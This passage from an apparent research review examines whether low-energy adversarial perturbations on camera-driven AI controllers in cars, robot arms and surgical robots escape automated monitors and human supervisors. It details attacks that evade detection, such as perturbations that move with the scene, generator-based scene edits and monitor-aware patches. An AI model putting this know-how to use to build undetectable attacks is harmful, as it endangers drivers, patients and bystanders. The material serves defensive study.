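Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the illusory attack to the sensitivity of this monitor, so another monitor might do better. Detection rates of 0% are also suspicious, because a monitor that flags 3% of clean episodes should flag about 30 in 1,000. An attack that triggers no flags has made the history look more regular than real ones, and a test for unusually low anomaly scores might catch it.

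The illusory attack may have stayed further below the limits of 0.05 and 0.2 than SA-MDP did. That can't explain why the perfect version passed as normal, since it had no tight limit. The same norm also means a much smaller change per value in a camera image. A norm of 0.2 is a typical change of about 5% per value when spread over 17 values, each scaled by its largest observed size, but less than half a grey level per colour value when spread over a 64×64 colour image.

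### What people saw in the same attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed videos of the pendulum and the cart to ten university students who didn't know the purpose of the study. The students first watched a clean introductory video of each system. They then saw 18 pendulum videos of 100 frames and 24 cart videos of 10 frames, six per condition, and said whether the system in each was the same as in the introduction. All the attacks had a norm limit of 0.2. The table gives the share of videos that the students called different.

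| Condition | Pendulum | CartPole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| MNP | not tested | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The students clearly noticed the conventional attacks, although they also raised false alarms on a third of the clean videos. For SA-MDP, d′ is about 2.3 on the pendulum videos and 0.8 on the much shorter cart videos. For the illusory attack, it is close to zero, with no statistically significant difference from the clean videos.

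With so few people, the test could have missed a real difference. The percentages match counts out of 54, which nine people judging six videos each would produce. If so, and if each answer is treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference between illusory and clean videos is about 13 percentage points.

The students watched an animation of a moving object and judged whether it moved naturally, rather than looking for speckle in a camera image. The illusory attack in the videos had a penalty on the largest deviation as well as the L2 penalty used in training, which applies to the gap between each observation and the one predicted from the previous step. If the extra penalty applied to the same gap, it made the movement smoother, and the attack in the videos may have been harder to spot than the one the monitor faced. Every attack had the same norm limit, so the test didn't measure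 how changing the energy would affect detection.

### Changing what the image shows

According to Sun and colleagues, illusory attacks don't scale to images. Their attack, SHIFT, uses an image generator to change what a frame shows, for example by removing a pedestrian from a car's camera view. One version, SHIFT-O, keeps the rest of the frame close to the real scene. The other, SHIFT-I, shows an imagined sequence that is consistent with itself but drifts from reality.

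Such a change exceeds any small L∞ bound but can have little energy. Suppose an object covers 40 pixels of an 84×84 grey image and differs from the road behind it by 100 grey levels. Removing it changes each of those pixels by almost seven times the 15/255 bound, but the L2 norm is only 2.5. Changing every pixel by 15/255 gives an L2 norm of 4.9 and about four times the energy.

In Freeway, both frame-to-frame monitors missed SHIFT-O (SSIM 0.999) and SHIFT-I (SSIM 0.990). With the image-cleaning defence in place, the agent's score fell to 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I, compared with about 30 under the norm-limited attacks at 1/255. Both monitors caught MinBest at an average distance between frames of 0.88 but missed SHIFT-O at 0.89, so the average alone doesn't determine what they flag.

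Another test used a detector for images made by diffusion models, the type of generator SHIFT uses. It flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames in Pong and Freeway, but under 5% of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues suspect that steering the generator towards harmful frames also makes its output less like the images the detector flags as generated.

They argue that no current attack can change the meaning of a frame while also fitting the history and staying close to the real scene. When SHIFT-O makes a pedestrian vanish, it breaks the continuity of the scene, and a monitor with enough information about how pedestrians move could flag the change. SHIFT-I stays consistent with the history, but a monitor would detect it by comparing its frames with a single trustworthy view of the real scene.

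### Checking the image against the joints

Joint sensors provide a partial view of that kind. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use them to protect robot arms whose policies take camera images and written instructions. Their monitor first works out from the joint readings which parts of the image the arm should cover. It then takes the policy's own visual features and gives each small region k of the image a weight πₖ according to how much it resembles the robot, with the weights adding up to 1. If dₖ is the distance from region k to the nearest place where the arm should be, the score is

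√(π₁d₁² + π₂d₂² + …).

The score is near zero when everything that looks like the robot is where it should be given the robot's joint positions. If a tenth of the weight falls on regions 8 units away, the score rises to √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5.

The attacks in this study are visible patches that aren't designed to have low energy. One condition adds a second, natural-looking robot arm to the picture. The table gives the average AUC for the policy OpenVLA over four sets of simulated tasks. The other three detectors use only the image. Deep kNN compares features, as DkNN does, and Jedi looks for regions with unusual local entropy.

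| Attack | Joint check | Deep kNN | Feature squeezing | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Hijack patch | 99.2% | 99.0% | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| UADA patch | 99.8% | 95.2% | 92.1% | 95.1% |
| TMA patch | 99.8% | 94.2% | 92.2% | 98.3% |
| Second robot arm | 97.4% | 78.1% | 53.3% | 50.1% |

The image-only detectors did well on the patches, which contain odd patterns. Two of them performed close to chance on the extra arm because nothing in the picture looked artificial. The joint check still worked because the joint readings came from only one arm. On a second policy, π₀, the joint check scored 95.0% for the extra arm, although Deep kNN was slightly better on the patches.

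On a real robot arm, an adversarial patch cut the number of successful trials from 19 out of 20 to 5. The monitor flagged all 20 attacked trials, and with a defence that masks the suspicious regions, the robot completed 16. Twenty trials are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since a monitor that catches only 86% of attacks would flag all 20 about 5% of the time. In simulation, the defence changed the success rate on clean tasks by at most three percentage points, so false alarms did little harm there.

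Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the monitor. When the attackers put enough weight on evading it, the patch became no more harmful than random noise. With less weight on evasion, the patch still did damage but the monitor detected it. The test covered one set of tasks and one type of attack, so a better adaptive attack may exist.

The check can miss attacks for reasons unrelated to their energy. If an attack makes the policy mistake a cup for a bowl without affecting how it sees the arm, the score doesn't change. A faint perturbation would trigger the check only if it disturbed the policy's view of the robot. Wang and colleagues didn't test any faint perturbations, so their results don't show whether lower energy helps an attack evade this monitor.

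### Energy and consistency compared

Only Franzmeyer and colleagues' study allows a direct comparison between lowering the norm limit and requiring a normal trajectory. Reducing SA-MDP's norm limit to a quarter of its value lowered the detection rate by 0 to 24 percentage points, depending on the task. Requiring a normal trajectory at the same limit of 0.2 lowered it by 94 to 100 points.

The gap would probably be smaller for cameras. Let c be the size of the inconsistency relative to the perturbation, ||δₜ − Jδₜ₋₁||₂/||δₜ||₂. For a monitor that knows which residual pattern to look for, and whose prediction errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, sensitivity in one frame is

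d′ = c·||δₜ||₂/σ.

If the prediction preserves the pattern's norm, c is 0 for a perturbation that moves with the scene, about 1.4 for unrelated patterns of equal strength, and 2 for a pattern that reverses in every frame. Halving c helps the attacker as much as halving the norm. In a simulator with almost no prediction error, an attacker who relied on a smaller norm would have to reduce it almost to zero, so making the perturbation move with the scene is the practical way to avoid detection. Camera noise and hard-to-predict scenes increase σ, and a moderate cut in energy may then be enough, as it was for PGD and PA-AD in Freeway.

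This also means energy can't be used to rank different attacks against a monitor that follows the sequence. A strong perturbation with c near zero can go undetected while a much weaker one that flickers triggers the alarm. Lowering the energy is a dependable way to avoid such a monitor only if the perturbation keeps the same pattern over time, and even then the controller's actions or joint readings may reveal the attack.

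## Do people supervising a camera-driven controller miss lower-energy perturbations?

A person supervising a controller can notice an attack because the image looks wrong or because the machine misbehaves. Lowering a perturbation's energy can make the image look more normal, but it hides the misbehaviour only if it also reduces the effect on the controller. The ten students who watched illusory attacks judged only how a system moved, and participants in the still-image studies judged only pictures. A surgeon watching a robot through a camera can see both the image and the robot's movements, while a driver watching the road may see only the car's behaviour.

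A perturbation can also fool a network without causing any misbehaviour for a supervisor to notice. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which attacks had a misdetection rate above 70% but did not affect the driving system as a whole when tests included tracking, planning and control.

Noticing an attack helps only if it leaves enough time to act:

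time to notice + time to act < time until harm.

A supervisor can take longer to notice an adversarial image when the perturbation has lower energy. But if the machine does harm within a second of going wrong, a supervisor who notices only its behaviour will be too late whatever the perturbation's energy.

### How long a driver has

Lane-centring software steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tested the lane-centring function of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to ordinary cars. The perturbation looked like dirt on a patch of road, where a driver could see it. An attack succeeded if it made the car touch the lane line within 2.5 seconds, which required 0.735 metres of sideways drift on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road.

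The 2.5 seconds come from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to respond. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. Drivers who have handed over the steering may need longer. In a simulator study that Sato and colleagues cite, 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the automation stopped working.

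In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the car drifted the required distance in about 0.9 seconds on average. A driver with a typical reaction time who waited for the car to swerve would therefore react too late. To prevent the drift, the driver would have to notice the patch beforehand and decide to take over because of it.

Warning systems didn't add much time for a driver to react. Sato and colleagues also reproduced the software's errors in a real car, which hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs. The collision warning sounded in five of those runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic brakes never activated.

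Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, found a similar problem with OpenPilot's cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In their road test with a mock-up of a car, the warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision, also less than the usual reaction time.

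### Lower energy within the same attack

Both driving studies penalised the size of the perturbation and tried three penalty weights, λ. The penalty lowered the energy but left the largest change almost constant, as the simple linear model of a penalised attack predicts. The table gives the results for lane centring. The L2 figures in the lane-centring study are averages per pixel value, so they appear to be RMS changes.

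| Penalty weight, λ | Success | Mean time to failure | RMS change | RMS change in grey levels | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.886 s | 0.109 | 28 | 0.200 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.887 s | 0.066 | 17 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 97.5% | 0.903 s | 0.045 | 11 | 0.201 |

Raising the penalty from its weakest setting to its strongest reduced the energy by about 83%. At the strongest setting, the attack failed in two of the 80 scenarios, and the car took 0.017 seconds longer to drift out of position. A supervisor watching only the car's movement would have gained almost nothing from the reduction in energy.

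Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people with driving experience on Mechanical Turk to find out whether drivers would react to the patches themselves. They asked participants to imagine that the software was steering and showed them the driver's view at five moments, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would reach the lane line. At each moment, participants said whether they would take over. They also judged a road patch without the dirt pattern, and nobody told them that the survey was about security.

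Slightly more people chose to take over when the penalty was weaker and the pattern therefore had more energy. At 2.5 seconds before failure, when a typical driver could still respond, fewer than 20% would have taken over at the weakest penalty. At the two stronger penalties, fewer than 15% would have, similar to the rate for the clean patch. Even rates of 20% for a perturbed patch and 15% for a clean one would give a d′ of only about 0.2.

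The take-over rate also rose as the car approached, because the pattern looked larger and clearer. A nearer patch covers more pixels, so the perturbation's energy in the camera frame rises even if the pattern on the road is unchanged. Still, just before the attack took effect, fewer than 25% of participants would have taken over at the weakest penalty.

These answers don't show that the pattern was hard to see. With an RMS change of 28 grey levels, many participants probably saw it and took it for ordinary dirt. The patch could be non-suspicious but still distinguishable from a clean one. Sato and colleagues also excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road, which removed the most cautious people and probably lowered all the take-over rates.

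In the cruise-control study, the perturbation covered only the vehicle ahead and existed only in the camera image, so a driver looking through the windscreen could not have seen it, but the car's driver-assistance display could show it. The table gives results from simulated drives with no driver or emergency brakes to intervene. UIQ is an older measure related to SSIM that also equals 1 for identical images, and RMSE is another name for the RMS change.

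| Penalty weight, λ | Success | L2 norm | Largest change | RMSE (× 10⁻⁵) | UIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.184 | 0.015 | 1.319 | 0.993 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.128 | 0.015 | 1.168 | 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 0.086 | 0.015 | 1.061 | 0.993 |

Judging by the L2 norms, perturbations made with the strongest penalty had 78% less energy than those made with the weakest, and their success rate was less than one percentage point lower. The size of the energy reduction is uncertain, because the RMSE should be proportional to the L2 norm for images of one size, yet the norm fell by 53% and the RMSE by only 20%. If the RMSE is more accurate, the energy fell by about 35%. UIQ was unchanged to three decimal places, so it would not have revealed the reduction.

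Zhou and colleagues then tested 30 people with driving experience in the driver's seat of a parked car. The participants watched recorded highway videos on the car's display and said whether they had noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control. They then answered the same question about a single frame from each video, with details enlarged.

At the two stronger penalties, no participants would have taken over because of the videos, and fewer than 20% would have because of the still frames. Take-over rates rose as the penalty weakened. More than three-quarters of participants noticed a comparison attack that used random changes, so they could react to an obvious perturbation on the same display.

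With 30 people, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The higher rate for still frames may mean that people miss a faint pattern in a moving scene, but enlarging the details also made the pattern easier to find. All five sets of videos contained perturbations, so the study could not measure how often people would take over when there was no perturbation. This matters for the still frames because an unaltered picture might also have worried some participants.

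Participants also didn't see or feel the car misbehave, because it was parked and the perturbations were added to an earlier drive. The question combined noticing a change with thinking it dangerous, so the share who noticed something may have been higher than the take-over rate.

### A simulated driver with a fixed threshold

Zhou and colleagues also included a simulated driver in their computer tests. It brakes 2.5 seconds after a warning or after certain kinds of abnormal driving, such as unexpected acceleration, a speed more than 10% above the set speed, or a gap of less than one car length. It also reacts if the average change within the perturbed area exceeds a threshold (15% by default).

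The largest change in their attack was 0.015, or 1.5%, so the average change could never reach the 15% threshold, whatever the perturbation's energy. By construction, this driver cannot see the attack and can only notice its effects.

They then made the simulated driver more sensitive by lowering the threshold at which it reacted. The attack's success rate necessarily stayed at 82.6% for all thresholds above 1.5%. At a threshold of 1%, the driver reacted to the perturbation in 79.6% of runs and the attack succeeded in the other 20.4%. At 0.5%, the driver reacted every time and the attack never succeeded.

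| Threshold for the average change | In grey levels | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (default) | 38 | 82.6% |
| 2% | 5 | 82.6% |
| 1% | 2.6 | 20.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.3 | 0% |

The outcome therefore depends on real drivers' thresholds, which the simulation can't measure. Participants in the experiment by Sen and colleagues first noticed a sign attack on a photograph at about 4 grey levels per value, or 1.6%, which is close to the point where the simulated result changes and far below 15%. But they could compare the picture with the original for as long as they wanted, while a driver glancing at a display might need a much larger change. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed thresholds may affect their results.

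The simulation is more informative about behaviour. With the emergency brakes switched off or relying on the same altered images as the cruise control, the controller's misbehaviour triggered some safety intervention in every run at the default threshold. The intervention usually came too late, and 82.6% of runs ended in a collision. When the brakes used a separate, unaltered camera, the attack's success rate fell to 48.7%.

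Zhou and colleagues compared the image attack with one that changed the car's acceleration commands instead of the images. With the emergency brakes off, the command attack succeeded in 81.9% of runs, almost the same as the image attack. It did so with no image perturbation, so reducing the image attack's energy further could hardly have helped that attack get past this simulated driver. With the brakes on, the command attack succeeded in only 20.3% of runs, while the image attack succeeded in 82.6% when the brakes relied on the altered images and 48.7% when they had their own camera. Zhou and colleagues attribute the 48.7% to gradual changes in the car's movement, which delayed the brakes.

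### Noticing that a robot misbehaves

In telesurgery, a surgeon operates a robot from a console that may be far from the patient. Researchers are developing policies that could carry out repetitive parts of an operation while the surgeon supervises. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, attacked three such policies on artificial tissue. The policies are not yet in clinical use.

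The researchers tested human supervision on debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound. In their version of the task, the robot had to pick up a piece of foam and drop it in a container. Nine students from their laboratory, none of whom had worked on the project, watched recordings from the surgeon's console and pressed a key when they noticed anomalous behaviour. The 27 trials covered a universal perturbation, PGD, and a photometric attack that resembles changes in brightness, contrast or tone.

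The table compares the time to notice each attack with its image scores. The SSIM ranges cover the three policies in the debridement task. Frame-to-frame SSIM compares consecutive attacked frames, so a lower score means the image changes more from one frame to the next.

| Attack | SSIM with the clean image | Frame-to-frame SSIM | Mean time to notice | Deviation of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
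| PGD | 0.96–0.97 | 0.936–0.991 | 1.8 ± 0.6 s | 12.1 ± 1.4 mm |
| Photometric | 0.68–0.81 | 0.986–0.987 | 5.2 ± 1.1 s | 43.4 ± 1.2 mm |
| Universal | 0.94–0.95 | 0.989–0.993 | 6.3 ± 1.2 s | 11.7 ± 2.0 mm |

PGD had the highest similarity to the clean images, but the students noticed it first. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a visible slowdown in the video, because PGD had to compute a new perturbation for every frame. This took 0.08 to 4.6 seconds per frame on average, depending on the policy, while the photometric attack needed less than 0.01 seconds and the universal one almost no time. Slow video can reveal an attack even if its perturbation is too faint to see. A faster computer would reduce the delay without changing the perturbation.

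Some of what the students noticed could also have been flicker in PGD's pattern, since its frame-to-frame SSIM was clearly lower than that of the other attacks on two of the three policies. The slowdown and the flicker occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The photometric attack had the lowest SSIM in this task, but the students took more than five seconds on average to notice it. Without a clean image for comparison, a change in overall tone can look like ordinary lighting. The photometric attack also doesn't always alter images the most as measured by SSIM. In a second task, suturing, it scored 0.94 or 0.95 on two of the policies, higher than PGD's 0.91.

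For the photometric and universal attacks, the students tended to press the key after the gripper had drifted off the work area or missed its grasp, so they were apparently reacting to the robot's behaviour rather than to the look of the image. If the table gives the deviations at the moment of the key press, the gripper had strayed almost four times as far under the photometric attack as under the universal one, so the students did not react at any fixed amount of deviation.

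The policy also affects how visible the misbehaviour is. Two of the policies tended to fail by abruptly moving the gripper far past its target. The third moved more smoothly while its errors built up, which might give a viewer less to notice at first. Perturbations of equal energy could therefore be easier to notice with one policy than with another.

By contrast, random noise changed the images but caused almost no misbehaviour. In the debridement task, its SSIM was 0.96 to 0.97, the same as PGD's. The three policies completed 90%, 80% and 60% of trials with the noise, compared with 90%, 90% and 70% on clean images, whereas PGD reduced all three to zero. A supervisor watching the robot would have little chance of noticing the noise and would not need to notice it.

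Jin and colleagues call the experiment informal, and it supports only limited conclusions. They don't say whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. PGD's shorter time stands out either way, but the gap between the photometric and universal attacks could be chance if the figures are standard errors. They also don't report how often students pressed the key during clean recordings or how many attacks they missed, so the students' hit and false-positive rates are unknown.

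Unlike a surgeon in the middle of an operation, the students also knew that they were looking for something anomalous, but a surgeon knows much better how the instrument should move. Jin and colleagues didn't match the attacks' energy or report their L2 norms, and the photometric attack had no fixed limit on its size. That attack's low SSIM suggests a large change, but doesn't establish that it used the most energy.

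### Do weaker perturbations survive compression?

A faint perturbation that a supervisor misses does no harm if image processing removes it before it reaches the controller. Jin and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 with one policy on the debridement task, running ten trials per condition. Without compression, the policy completed 90% of trials on clean images.

| Attack | Task success without compression | Task success with compression |
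|---|---|---|
| Universal | 60% | 80% |
| PGD | 0% | 30% |
| Photometric | 0% | 0% |

Jin and colleagues suggest that compression removes the small changes to individual pixels in the universal and PGD perturbations but preserves the photometric attack's broad changes in tone. An attacker who keeps each change small to avoid notice may therefore produce a perturbation that ordinary processing weakens.

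Ten trials are too few to measure these gains well. The rise from six successes to eight could easily be chance. For PGD, all three successes in the 20 trials were in the compressed group, which would happen about one time in ten if compression had no effect.

Compression was less useful in the driving studies. Zhou and colleagues found that JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels could lower the attack's success rate only at settings that also made the car unsafe on clean images. At settings where the car drove safely on clean images, the attack always succeeded. Gaussian noise and median smoothing didn't stop the attack at any setting.

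Sato and colleagues tested the same four methods and a fifth that reconstructs the image with a neural network. When a method still let the car drive correctly in every clean scenario, the attack succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases. They point out that researchers developed these methods mainly for perturbations that people can't see, whereas the dirt pattern was visible. None of the three studies tested compression on the same perturbation at different energies.

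Retraining the surgical policy to resist attacks did more harm than good. Its success rate on clean images fell from 90% to 30%, and it completed 30% of trials under the universal attack, 20% under PGD and none under the photometric attack. A supervisor would often see this policy fail without any attack, so an attack would be harder to recognise from the policy's behaviour alone.

### Testing energy on its own

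None of these studies varied energy alone. The driving studies came closest. They changed the penalty within one attack, and people reacted less as it rose, but a stronger penalty can change a perturbation's shape as well as its energy. The telesurgery study compared three attacks that also differed in pattern, computing time and effect on the robot.

| Study | Energy varied within one attack | People saw misbehaviour | Clean condition for people |
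|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring | Yes, with the shape free to change | No | Yes |
| Cruise control | Yes, with the shape free to change | No | No |
| Telesurgery | No | Yes | No |

A better experiment would start with one perturbation and multiply it by 0, ¼, ½ and 1. Its energy would then be 0, 1/16, ¼ and 1 times the original, and its shape would stay the same, as long as the experimenters avoid clipping and rounding. All versions would need the same frame rate and starting moment, so that supervisors couldn't identify any of them from a slow video.

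Weakening the perturbation would normally also change what the machine does. To prevent that, the experimenters could record one normal run and one in which the machine misbehaves, then add each version of the perturbation to both recordings, giving eight conditions. Some would be artificial, such as a severe swerve with no perturbation in the image, but they would separate noticing the perturbation from noticing the machine misbehave.

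Participants would report whether the image looked altered and whether the machine was behaving abnormally, and the experimenters would time each answer. Runs in which a participant never noticed anything would have to count as misses instead of being excluded from the average. The run with no perturbation would give the false-positive rate for both questions, which is needed to calculate d′.

If lower energy only makes the perturbation harder to see, d′ for the first question should fall as the perturbation weakens, while people should notice the swerve equally well at every strength. If seeing the perturbation also makes people more alert to controller errors, they should notice the swerve sooner at higher energies.

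The test would need far more people than the nine students or the 30 drivers. If each participant watched one video, the experimenters would need about 250 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between take-over rates of 15% and 25% at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer would be enough if each person watched several videos, but people who have seen an obvious perturbation may start looking for fainter ones.

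Two additions would bring the test closer to real supervision. Experimenters could compare a penalised perturbation with a scaled-down copy of the unpenalised one at equal energy, which would show whether the new shape is easier or harder to notice. They could also use a driving simulator in which each perturbation acts on the controller and participants can take over at any time, then count how often people intervene soon enough to prevent a crash.
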